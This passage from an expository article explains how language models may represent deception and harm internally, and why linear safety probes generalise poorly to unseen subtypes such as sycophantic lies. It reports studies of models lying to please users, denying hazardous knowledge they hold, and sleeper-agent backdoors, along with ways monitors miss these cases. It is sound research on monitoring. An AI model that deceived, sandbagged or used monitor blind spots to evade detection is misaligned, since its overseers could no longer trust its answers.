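# Compact and diffuse representations of safety-relevant concepts in neural networks, and what they mean for probes

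## Activations, probes and the shapes a concept can take

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output and estimates whether some property holds, such as whether a noun is plural, a request is harmful, or the network's own answer is a lie. Probes appeal to people who build safety monitors because they take very little compute to run and might detect lies that can't be detected from the text alone. But no set of training examples covers every way to lie or do harm. How well a probe works on cases outside its training examples depends largely on how the network represents the concept internally, including whether it represents every kind of lie in the same way or each kind differently.

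Lie-detection probes are usually trained on lies the model was instructed to tell. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives a typical pair of prompts: one asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, the other a deceptive person, and the reply opens with the same words in both cases. The probe learns to tell the two situations apart. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood could detect lies told to please a user. The researchers asked Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a multiple-choice science question and noted its answer, say A. They then asked again, adding a short biography of a user who had a doctorate and believed the answer was D. If the model switched to D, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie; an answer of A to a user who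 favoured A served as the honest control. The probes, including some from earlier researchers, scored about 0.55 on these replies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The network may not represent sycophantic lies separately from other lies. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads (components that carry information between words) most active in sycophancy with those most active in instructed lying, and finds that the two rankings correlate at 0.73 to 0.93 across seven open models. Ying and colleagues also found that one probe trained on all their kinds of lie together did well on all of them. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why a probe might fail in a new setting. The probe may have learned something that merely accompanied the concept in the training data, or the network may encode the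 concept differently in the new context. These problems need different remedies, because searching for a direction that stays the same across contexts removes features that merely accompanied the concept, but also discards part of the concept if its encoding varies.

### Activations and layers

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and revises that vector through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard architecture, a layer adds to the vector and leaves the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

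h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where Attn brings in information from other tokens, h′ is the vector after that addition, and MLP transforms each token's vector on its own. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value at a given layer is an activation, and activation space is the space of all such vectors, with one axis per hidden dimension: 8,192 axes in Llama-3.3-70B. The individual axes of the residual stream have no special standing, since one could rotate them, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. Researchers therefore look for directions, vectors in activation space along which a concept is supposed to vary. They need the activations themselves for this, so most published measurements come from open models of roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters.

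### The linear probe

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation *x* and turns it into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here *w* holds one weight per axis and so defines a direction, *b* shifts the threshold, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To get a probe for harm, Karlekar and colleagues collect harmful and harmless prompts, record the activation at each prompt's last token, and fit *w* to separate the two groups. The simplest choice of *w* needs no fitting at all. It is the difference-of-means direction, the mean activation of the examples with the concept minus the mean of those without it:

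w = μ₁ − μ₀

Suppose activation space had only two axes. Three harmless prompts sit at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and three harmful ones at (3, 0), (5, 2) and (7, 4). Each group spreads along the diagonal for some reason unrelated to harm, perhaps the length of the prompt. The means are (2, 2) and (5, 2), so the difference-of-means direction is (3, 0), which points along the first axis. On that axis, the harmful prompts score 3, 5 and 7 and the harmless ones 0, 2 and 4. This ranking is decent, but it puts the harmless prompt at 4 above the harmful one at 3. Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting *w*, does better here. It finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the diagonal spread, so every harmful prompt scores 3 and every harmless one 0.

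The improvement has a drawback, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) illustrate with a similar picture in *The Geometry of Truth*. In our example, harm moves a prompt due east, but logistic regression has tilted the probe to the south-east to suit the other feature. A new harmless prompt at (0, −4) would therefore score 4 and set off the alarm, whereas the difference-of-means direction would give it 0. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on Llama-2 models, difference-of-means probes classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and found directions with more effect on the model's output. When the new data come from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark recommend tilting the difference-of-means probe by multiplying its direction by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix.

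### The linear representation hypothesis

All this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) link its prominence to a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the space had a direction for gender. The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. One popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on the early tests but under 30% on a larger one.

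Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its modern form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argued that directions are the natural format for a network whose layers consist mostly of linear functions, because the next layer can then pick out a concept in a single step. They also showed how a network can use overlapping directions to store more concepts than it has dimensions, which they named superposition. In one of their miniature networks, five features shared two dimensions, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature also looks like weak activity in several others, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

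Researchers quickly found evidence of linear directions for sentiment, geography, dates and the truth of simple statements. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a small model trained on Othello games. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when they had to distinguish black pieces from white ones. When they had to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. How well a linear probe detects a concept can therefore depend on how the researcher defines it.

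The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent every concept as a direction, has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several models represent numbers along a spiral. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is hard to refute but doesn't help predict whether any other concept is one. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. We therefore can't assume that harmfulness or deception has its own direction.

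Superposition also motivates the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where *z* lists how strongly each entry is active, *D* reconstructs the activation *h* from that list, and the penalty λ pushes most of the list to zero. Each entry, or SAE feature, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input. Unlike a probe, which uses labelled examples to find one direction, an SAE finds thousands or millions of directions without labels. People or other models must then interpret these directions, and experiments are needed to determine whether any of them matches a given safety concept.

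### Five shapes

A direction is only one of the forms a concept might take. The table lists five forms and how a linear probe should behave under each when tested on a subtype that was missing from its training data. A subtype is a kind of case within the category, such as sycophantic lying within deception.

| Shape | Where the cases lie | Linear probe on an unseen subtype |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Every subtype differs from the non-cases by a shift along the same vector | Ranks it about as well as the subtypes in training |
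| One cluster | All cases fill one region around a common centre | Catches typical members, is weaker near the edge |
| Several separate clusters | Each subtype has a region of its own | Near or below chance, unless the new region happens to fall on the right side |
| Curved surface (manifold) | Cases vary smoothly along a bent line or sheet | Works close to the training cases and worsens with distance along the curve |
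| Combination of elements | Only inputs with several simpler elements together count | Works where the same elements recur, with false alarms when one is strong and another absent |

These shapes are idealisations, and they overlap. For example, many directions together can produce a cluster. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, which score high on furriness, pointed ears and many other features, so their activations lie near one another. Prototype theory describes categories of this kind, in which membership depends on closeness to a typical member.

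A probe can fail badly when a concept forms separate clusters. Suppose the two-axis example also has a second type of harmful prompt, at (0, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 7). These lie above the harmless prompts, not to their right like the original type. On the difference-of-means direction they score 0, 2 and 4, the same as the harmless prompts, so the probe cannot tell them apart. On the direction from logistic regression they all score −3, and the probe rates them safer than any harmless prompt. Retraining a linear probe on both types would not fix this, because the harmless prompts lie between them. This problem is much rarer with thousands of axes, where a probe can often find one direction that works for both types, though that direction may not work for a third.

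Scores decline more gradually when a concept lies on a curved surface. If the days of the week sit evenly on a circle, the direction from the centre to Monday gives Tuesday 62% of Monday's score, Wednesday −22% and Thursday −90%. A conjunctive concept requires several elements together. For example, a request might count as dangerous only if it combines a hazardous subject with an intent to hurt someone. A linear probe adds up the evidence for each element, so a toxicology lecture with enough chemistry may cross the threshold without any ill intent.

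We call a concept compact if one direction, one region or a few SAE features recover all its subtypes, including subtypes that weren't used to find that direction, region or set of features. We call it diffuse if its subtypes lie along different directions or in separate regions, so that no single direction or region covers them all. "Compact" can mean that few directions suffice or that the points lie close together, and a concept may have one property without the other. For example, when Ying and colleagues plotted activations along the directions of greatest variation, the points for true and false statements were scattered and thoroughly mixed, but within each dataset linear probes still separated them almost perfectly along a single direction.

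A probe can also succeed even if its direction has little to do with the concept it is meant to detect. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in its input. The detector used the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers when the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous. It identified the triggered cases almost without error. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to triggered and ordinary activations forming two groups so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the detector's success is weak evidence that its direction has anything to do with danger.

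### Present, readable, used

When a probe scores well, people often say the network "represents" the concept. They may mean that the activations contain the information, that a linear probe can read it, or that later layers use it to produce the output. The Othello model's activations contained the colour of a piece in the sense that it could be worked out from "mine or yours" and whose turn it was, but a linear probe read it poorly. A more flexible probe might succeed, but it might do so by computing the answer itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it fits those nearly as well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that the network represents the concept.

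Whether the network uses the information is the question that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, said early work had largely taken for granted. Answering it requires an intervention. Steering adds a direction to the activations, ablation removes it, and the experimenter watches whether behaviour changes. To ablate *w*, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

x̃ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

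A change in behaviour is evidence of use. No change is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Experiments show that a probe can read a concept from activations the model doesn't use, and can fail to read it from activations the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image models that count objects. A probe recovers the count well from some final-layer activations, although swapping them no longer changes the answer. In the middle layers, swaps change the answer while probes recover little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divides SAE features into those that only the probe uses and those that also affect the model's output. Removing the shared features flips the output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only features. A monitor can still work by reading activations the model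 doesn't use, as long as the probe's readings stay correlated with the behaviour. But if later layers don't use what the probe reads, nothing in the computation maintains that correlation, and it may hold only on the data studied.

### Scoring and testing a probe

A probe outputs a score, so someone has to set a threshold before a monitor can use it to make decisions. The true positive rate is the share of positives that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. The usual summary, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. In the two-axis example, the difference-of-means direction orders eight of the nine original pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89, and logistic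 regression orders all nine correctly. On the northern prompts, their AUROCs are 0.5 and 0 respectively. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe detects a real difference between positives and negatives but ranks them in the wrong order.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss lies when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they demonstrably can answer. On Llama-3.3-70B, a benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 at layer 20. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well, generally scoring them above honest denials, but every lie fell below the threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

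The choice of test data matters at least as much. An in-distribution test uses the same kind of data as the training set, and an out-of-distribution test uses a different kind. A probe can easily score well in distribution for the wrong reason. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that in several training sets for lie detectors, the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) is enough to predict the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the label itself records whether the instruction was deceptive, not whether the model lied. If a model lies in 80% of cases when told to and in 5% when told to be honest, and both instructions are equally common, a label for the instruction and a label for actual lying agree 87.5% of the time. A probe can therefore do very well at predicting the instruction while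 its makers believe they are measuring lying.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B distinguishes test prompts from real use. They computed difference-of-means directions at all 80 layers, averaged each prompt's score over its tokens, and chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The probe they selected had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. When they applied their probes to other datasets with the same threshold, some generalised much better than others.

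Even an out-of-distribution test may change the topic but not the subtype. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well among five kinds of true and false statements, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, but failed on sycophantic lies.

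## Concepts as prototypes, clusters and regions

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that many categories have a prototype, or clearest case, with other members ranging from good examples to poor ones. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. Much of the earlier work in philosophy and psychology had assumed that each category has a list of criteria, and that anything meeting all of them is a full member and nothing else belongs.

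### Prototypes and family resemblance

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) explained this gradation by proposing that a member of a category seems more typical the more attributes it shares with other members. They borrowed the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that items can form a family without all having an element in common. For example, four items with the elements AB, BC, CD and DE form a family because each shares an element with the next.

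To test this, they took six categories, including fruit, furniture and weapons, with 20 items in each. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. They weighted each attribute from 1 to 20 by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the weights of an item's attributes to get its family resemblance score. In every category, this score put the items in nearly the same order as people's typicality ratings, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

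Of the categories Rosch and Mervis studied, weapons are the nearest to a safety concept. The five most typical weapons (gun, knife, sword, bomb and hand grenade) had nine attributes in common, while the five least typical (poison, scissors, words, foot and screwdriver) had none. No category had more than one attribute shared by all 20 of its items. Rosch and Mervis suggested that people believe in defining features because the best examples, which come to mind first, have a lot in common. Someone who writes training prompts for a harm probe could easily make the same mistake. A probe fitted to the features that guns and knives share may fail to detect poison or words.

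A category can form a single cluster around a centre even if its members have no attribute in common. In related work, 15 people per category rated how similar the items were to one another, and a scaling program placed similar items close together in a space. For weapons, family resemblance and closeness to the centre had a correlation of 0.95. Poor examples of a category will lie far from the centre, in different directions.

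By contrast, members of categories such as "chair" and "car" had many attributes in common. Harm and deception are at least as abstract as "weapon", so the looser pattern, with few shared attributes, seems the better guess for them. But these findings describe how people describe things, and a network may organise the same material differently.

### Convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors described this picture geometrically. In a conceptual space, each axis is a quality such as pitch, weight or hue, each object is a point, and each concept is a region. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) proposed such spaces as the higher-level theory of representation that neural networks lacked. His best-known claim, from 1990, is that a property is "natural only if the region is convex" (quoted in Strößner, *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual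 spaces*), where natural means roughly easy to process and useful in thought. A region is convex if every point between two of its members is also a member, so if green is a convex region, every shade between two greens is also green.

Gärdenfors and Williams connect convexity with prototypes in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*. Assigning every point to its nearest prototype divides the space into cells. These cells are all convex under Euclidean distance, but may not be under Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. With Manhattan distance they are still star-shaped, meaning that every point between the prototype and a member of the cell also belongs to the cell.

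Natural concepts may not have to be convex. Under Manhattan distance, a point lies "between" two others if it is anywhere in the box that has them as opposite corners. A convex region that contains a short toddler and a tall adult must then also contain tall toddlers, so it can't represent the correlation between height and age. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) instead uses star-shaped regions with fuzzy edges and adds a way to represent such correlations. Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, treat the question as open and propose that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space.

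Replying to a critic, Hernández-Conde, Gärdenfors also argues that a concept can be convex without having a prototype. Gärdenfors's examples are "long" and "heavy", which correspond to convex regions although there is no prototypical length or weight. This matters for probes because, if harmfulness resembles "heavy", activations further along its direction are always more harmful. If it instead resembles "bird", there is a best example, and activations beyond it are less typical.

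Activation space differs from a conceptual space because its axes were not built from similarity judgments, and the distance between two activations may depend as much on the length or format of the prompts as on their meaning. The idea that concepts are convex regions can still be tested in activation space by averaging the activations of two harmful prompts and checking whether the midpoint still reads as harmful. A flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap, so if harmful prompts filled one such region and harmless prompts another, some linear probe would work for every subtype of harm. The convexity condition is harder to meet for harmless prompts, because "harmless" covers whatever remains once harm is excluded, and that remainder has no particular reason to be convex. For example, if harmful cases form a ball with harmless ones all around it, the harmful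 region is convex but no linear probe can isolate it.

### From prototypes to linear probes

Choosing the nearer of two prototypes turns out to be the same thing as applying a linear probe. Let m₁ be the prototype of the concept and m₀ the prototype of everything else. An activation x belongs to the concept if

|x − m₁|² < |x − m₀|²

Multiplying out gives

|x|² − 2m₁·x + |m₁|² < |x|² − 2m₀·x + |m₀|²

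The term |x|² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

2(m₁ − m₀)·x + |m₀|² − |m₁|² > 0

This rule compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. If the prototypes are the two class means, its direction is the difference-of-means direction, and its boundary passes through the midpoint between them. For the two-axis example of harmful and harmless prompts, the rule is x₁ > 3.5.

Although the rule comes from prototypes, its score doesn't measure typicality. If the prototypes m₀ and m₁ are a distance D apart, an activation at m₁ scores D². An activation a further D beyond m₁, directly away from m₀, scores 3D², even though it is as far from m₁ as m₀ is. A linear probe therefore treats every concept like "heavy", with a score that keeps rising as an activation moves further in the concept's direction.

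With several prototypes on each side, the same cancellation happens for every pair. If the concept has prototypes p₁, p₂ and so on, and the rest has n₁, n₂ and so on, the score is

max_j (2p_j·x − |p_j|²) − max_i (2n_i·x − |n_i|²)

Each term is linear, so the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. Suppose the concept has prototypes at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and everything else has one prototype at the origin. A point then belongs to the concept if x₁ > 2 or x₂ > 2, which gives an L-shaped boundary. The region is not convex, because (3, 0) and (0, 3) are inside it but their midpoint (1.5, 1.5) is outside.

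So far the rule has ignored how widely each group spreads around its prototype. Gärdenfors and Williams discuss prototypes that are spheres with a radius r. Subtracting r from the distance |x − m| makes the boundary between two spheres of unequal size a hyperbola. Subtracting r² from the squared distance instead, to give |x − m|² − r², keeps the boundary flat because |x|² still cancels, but moves it towards the smaller sphere.

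Statisticians usually describe spread with a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean m and a covariance matrix Σ. If both groups have the same Σ, comparing their densities gives a linear probe with direction Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), which is Marks and Tegmark's tilted difference of means. If the covariances differ, a quadratic term remains:

½ xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x

In the extreme case, the two groups have the same mean. Suppose positives and negatives are equally common and both centred at 0 on one axis, but positives have a standard deviation of 1 and negatives have a standard deviation of 3. The best rule labels x positive when |x| < 1.57. A difference-of-means probe has no direction to use, because the difference is zero.

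The AI safety education organisation BlueDot set a puzzle about a small text classifier that detects eight properties of a short text. In one 64-dimensional layer, linear probes detected seven of them with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, a linear probe scored 0.487 and a small non-linear probe 0.987. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero along the direction for food, and other texts lie further from zero on both sides. The squared projection onto the food direction was enough to predict "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The puzzle is weak evidence about how often language models store features this way, but it shows that a feature can be present even when a linear probe performs at chance.

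### Concept activation regions

Training pushes a classifier to make its classes linearly separable, because its last step compares linear scores for them. Training does not push it to do the same for other concepts that people may want to read from its activations. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with the concept "striped" in a classifier that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras.

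If the four animals sit at the corners of a square, with tiger at (1, 1), zebra at (−1, −1), lion at (1, −1) and cow at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, but no line can separate tiger and zebra from lion and cow. For any weights w, the scores of the two striped animals add up to w·(1, 1) + w·(−1, −1) = 0. The scores of the two plain animals also add up to 0, so the striped animals can't both score higher than both plain ones. The activations still distinguish striped animals from plain ones, since each animal has its own cluster.

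Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace linear separability with a weaker requirement, which they call concept smoothness. It must be possible to divide the space into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and activations that lie close together in a well-populated area should fall on the same side. They call the first part the concept activation region. To find it, they use a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that is larger the closer two activations are. With N positive examples h⁺ and N negative examples h⁻, the concept density at a point h is

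ρ(h) = (1/N) Σₙ κ(h, h⁺ₙ) − (1/N) Σₙ κ(h, h⁻ₙ)

The density is positive where positive examples are concentrated and negative where negative examples are. With the kernel exp(−|h − h′|²/2) and one example per corner, the density is about 0.37 at the tiger and the zebra and −0.37 at the lion and the cow. It is exactly zero at the centre of the square and approaches zero far from all four corners. Evaluating this sum takes longer with every added example, so in practice Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which keeps only the examples that determine the boundary.

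They compared these regions with linear classifiers on image models for handwritten digits and for birds, and on a model that labels heartbeats. Each classifier was trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples. The regions classified new examples substantially better, especially in the later layers, and reflected more accurately how concepts relate to classes. For the bird model, the share of a species' pictures that fell inside a concept's region correlated at 0.86 with the share that had the attribute. The usual score based on linear directions correlated at 0.52, and wrongly associated American crows with yellow wings.

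The advantage over linear classifiers may not hold for large language models. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the linear classifiers' weakness partly to the later layers having few dimensions, about as many as there were examples. Language models have thousands of dimensions at every layer, which makes linear separation much easier. In one of Crabbé and van der Schaar's applications, a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, classifiers with a linear kernel recognised the five clinical grades with 90 to 100% accuracy.

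In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) lists a second assumption behind concept vectors besides separability. This is homogeneity, which means that a single vector must capture most of what the concept means. Walker studied small image models and built vectors from pairs of examples on either side of the boundary between two concepts. For handwritten digits, moving activations along these vectors almost always changed the model's output more than moving them along a linear classifier's direction. Two vectors may therefore separate the same examples but differ in how well they represent the relation between the concepts.

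### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Concept activation regions require labelled examples. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, look for regions without labels, using a statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, two small open language models. The model describes each activation as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

μ_k is the centre of region k. The columns of W_k are a few directions (ten in the main experiments) along which activations in that region vary, and z gives how far x lies along each. ε is noise that is independent across axes. Each region therefore has its own centre and its own shape, described by the covariance C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances.

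Fitting begins with a standard clustering of four million activations, whose cluster centres serve as the first guesses for μ_k. Gradient descent then adjusts the centres, the directions, the noise and the weight π_k of each region to make 100 million activations from ordinary text as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues fitted versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. To assign an activation, they compute the probability that each region produced it:

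R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σ_i π_i N(x | μ_i, C_i)

where N is the Gaussian density. This can differ from choosing the nearest centre. Suppose region A has its centre at 0 on some axis and a standard deviation of 3, while region B has its centre at 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A point at 3 is closer to B's centre, but if the regions have equal weight, A is responsible for it with a probability of about 60%, because such a distance is ordinary for A and unusual for B.

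Some regions were narrow and covered one word in varying contexts. One held the word "National", with directions inside it for sports leagues, historic registers and government committees. Others were broad, such as a region for genres of film and fiction. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, whereas Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000 regions. A region's label can mislead anyone searching for safety concepts. For example, one narrow region in Gemma gathers forms of "secure", and its internal directions separate email security and cryptography from fastening things together.

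Broad concepts often covered several regions. In Llama, separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings formed a neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions and asked a language model whether each had the same theme as its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour matched for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. For the 39% with no matching neighbour, nearness did not help in finding related regions. A probe for a broad concept would need either one direction that suits the whole neighbourhood or a list of its regions.

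Shafran and colleagues used a localization benchmark to test whether the regions play a part in the model's computation. On this benchmark, a method must isolate the part of an activation that carries a given variable, so that changing that part changes the model's answer accordingly. When the variable was a place's continent, their method scored 85.7 on Gemma, compared with 71.7 for SAE features and 84.2 for the best supervised method. The regions' centres alone were enough for geographical facts. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, however, using only the centres lowered the score from 80 to 39, which means this variable depended on variation within regions.

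The geographical result is weaker support for regions than it looks. Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single factor analyzer, with one centre and one set of directions for the whole space. It matched the mixture on those tasks, though it scored only 35% on Gemma's multiple-choice task. Continents and countries may therefore lie in one low-dimensional subspace that either method can find.

For steering, they moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

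x̃ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

A language model then rated the text for fluency and for how well it fitted a description of the region. The median score was roughly double that of SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher at the later of the two Llama layers, but not at the earlier one. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better, as did a supervised method. Each unsupervised method was tested on the concepts it had found, so part of the gap between them may reflect which concepts were easier to express. A comparison within the region-based method avoids this problem. When Shafran and colleagues added the centre to the activation as if it were a direction, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.12, which suggests that position in the space matters here as well as direction.

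None of these experiments targeted a safety concept. The localization tasks concerned geography and answer positions, and the steering tests used randomly chosen regions, though other researchers have applied centroids and neighbourhoods to unsafe prompts. Shafran and colleagues note that an activation unlike anything in the fitting data still goes to the nearest region, even if the fit is poor, and a safety monitor built on regions would have the same limitation. The monitor could use the resulting high reconstruction error to flag unfamiliar input, but such input is often harmless.

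### Overlapping regions in image generators

Regions of different concepts can also overlap. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, using one activation per prompt. For each concept, it computed the share of activations that lay within a set distance of an activation of some related concept. That distance was the median distance between the concept's own activations. The overlap was, for example, 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

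Wang and colleagues studied unlearning, which tries to make a model unable to draw something. Suppose an edit must reduce the chance that the model draws a horse from near 1 to at most ε, and that a shift of one unit in the activations changes this chance by at most L. The edit then has to move the horse activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, they prove that the average disturbance to those concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L. Measurements on 13 unlearning methods fitted this trade-off between removing a concept and preserving its neighbours. STEREO, the most thorough method, scored 32 out of 100 for preserving neighbouring concepts when it removed castles and 2 when it removed dogs. Gentler methods preserved the neighbouring concepts, but the edited models still drew a horse when asked for a jockey at a racetrack.

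Some of this overlap is between a category and its subtypes. The neighbours of "dog" include puppies and labradors, and "mare" alone accounts for 0.78 of the 0.81 for horses. A method that removes dogs ought to remove labradors too, so donkeys, which STEREO also ruined, are a better example of collateral damage. A similar problem for a safety monitor would be harmful and harmless requests whose activations lie close together. Closeness makes a boundary more sensitive to small errors, but it doesn't rule out a linear probe, since two groups can be near each other in most directions and still differ reliably in one.

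### Unseen subtypes and Cover's result

In a space with thousands of dimensions, the harder problem is usually that training examples are too easy to separate, so a rule can fit all of them and still miss other examples of the concept. Suppose there are three axes, with negatives at the origin and two subtypes of the concept, one at 4 on the first axis and one at 4 on the second. The mean of the positives is (2, 2, 0), and the nearest-prototype rule becomes x₁ + x₂ > 2, which classifies every training example correctly. But the rule would misclassify a third subtype at 4 on the third axis, because x₁ + x₂ is 0 there.

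| Activation | Probe score x₁ + x₂ | Distance to the positives' mean | Distance to nearest training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subtype (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Second subtype (0, 4, 0) | 4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Negative (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Unseen subtype (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 4.9 | 4 |

The unseen subtype gets the same score as a negative, so the probe misses it. A rule with one prototype per known subtype also misses it, because the closest prototype is the origin. The "prototype" at (2, 2, 0) is not a typical case, since no example lies there and the negatives are exactly as close to it as the positives are. Only the last column flags the unseen subtype, and it would also flag a strange but harmless prompt.

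Once the training data includes the third subtype, the rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 2 again separates everything, but it fails on a fourth subtype that lies on another axis. After each round of retraining, the probe classifies every case so far correctly, even though the only direction the subtypes share is the one that training constructs from their separate axes.

A result that Thomas Cover published in 1965 explains why success on training data is such poor evidence of a compact concept. Take d + 1 points in d dimensions that are in general position, which here means that they don't all lie on one hyperplane (the equivalent of a line in two dimensions or a plane in three). Label each of them +1 or −1 in any pattern at all. A linear probe reproduces the labels if it satisfies

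w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every point i

These are d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. They could fail to have a solution only if some choice of w and b, not all zero, gave w·xᵢ + b = 0 for every point. All the points would then lie on one hyperplane, which we assumed they do not, so a solution exists whatever the labels are. On a plane, this means that any three points not on one line can be separated however they are labelled. With four points separation can fail, as in the example of the striped animals, though 14 of the 16 ways to label the corners of a square are still separable.

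A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B's 8,192-dimensional activations can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 8,193 examples in general position. Many training sets for probes are smaller than that. Success on new prompts shows that the probe hasn't merely fitted random labels, since those wouldn't generalise. But it doesn't rule out a diffuse concept if the new prompts belong to the old subtypes. In the example, the probe would easily classify new cases near (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) correctly. Ying and colleagues got good results from one probe trained on all their kinds of lie, but for the same reason, those results are compatible with either a single shared direction for lying or several unrelated ones. Evidence about compactness comes from leaving a whole subtype out of training and then testing the probe on it.

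## Concepts as combinations of simpler elements

Deception seems to be a conjunctive concept, one that needs several elements together. On the usual definition, to deceive someone is to believe that a statement is false, assert it anyway, and aim to mislead. Someone who says something false but believes it is making an honest mistake, and an actor may knowingly say something false on stage with no aim to mislead. A phone scam might similarly combine a threat with a demand for payment, though either element can appear without the other, as threats do in thrillers and demands for payment do in invoices.

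A network could represent such a concept in two ways. It might compute the combination and give it its own direction, in which case a linear probe can detect "scam" as easily as it detects "threat". Or it might represent only the elements, in which case a linear probe would have to combine them with a weighted sum.

### What a weighted sum can do

Suppose a and b are the strengths of two elements, 0 when absent and 1 when present. A linear rule for "A and B" is

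a + b > 1.5

This rule is right in all four cases. But elements vary in strength, and a very strong threat with no demand for payment (a = 2, b = 0) also triggers it. Changing the weights doesn't fix this. If the rule w_A·a + w_B·b > t fires when both elements are present but not when only B is, then w_A + w_B > t ≥ w_B. So w_A is positive, and a large enough a will cross the threshold by itself.

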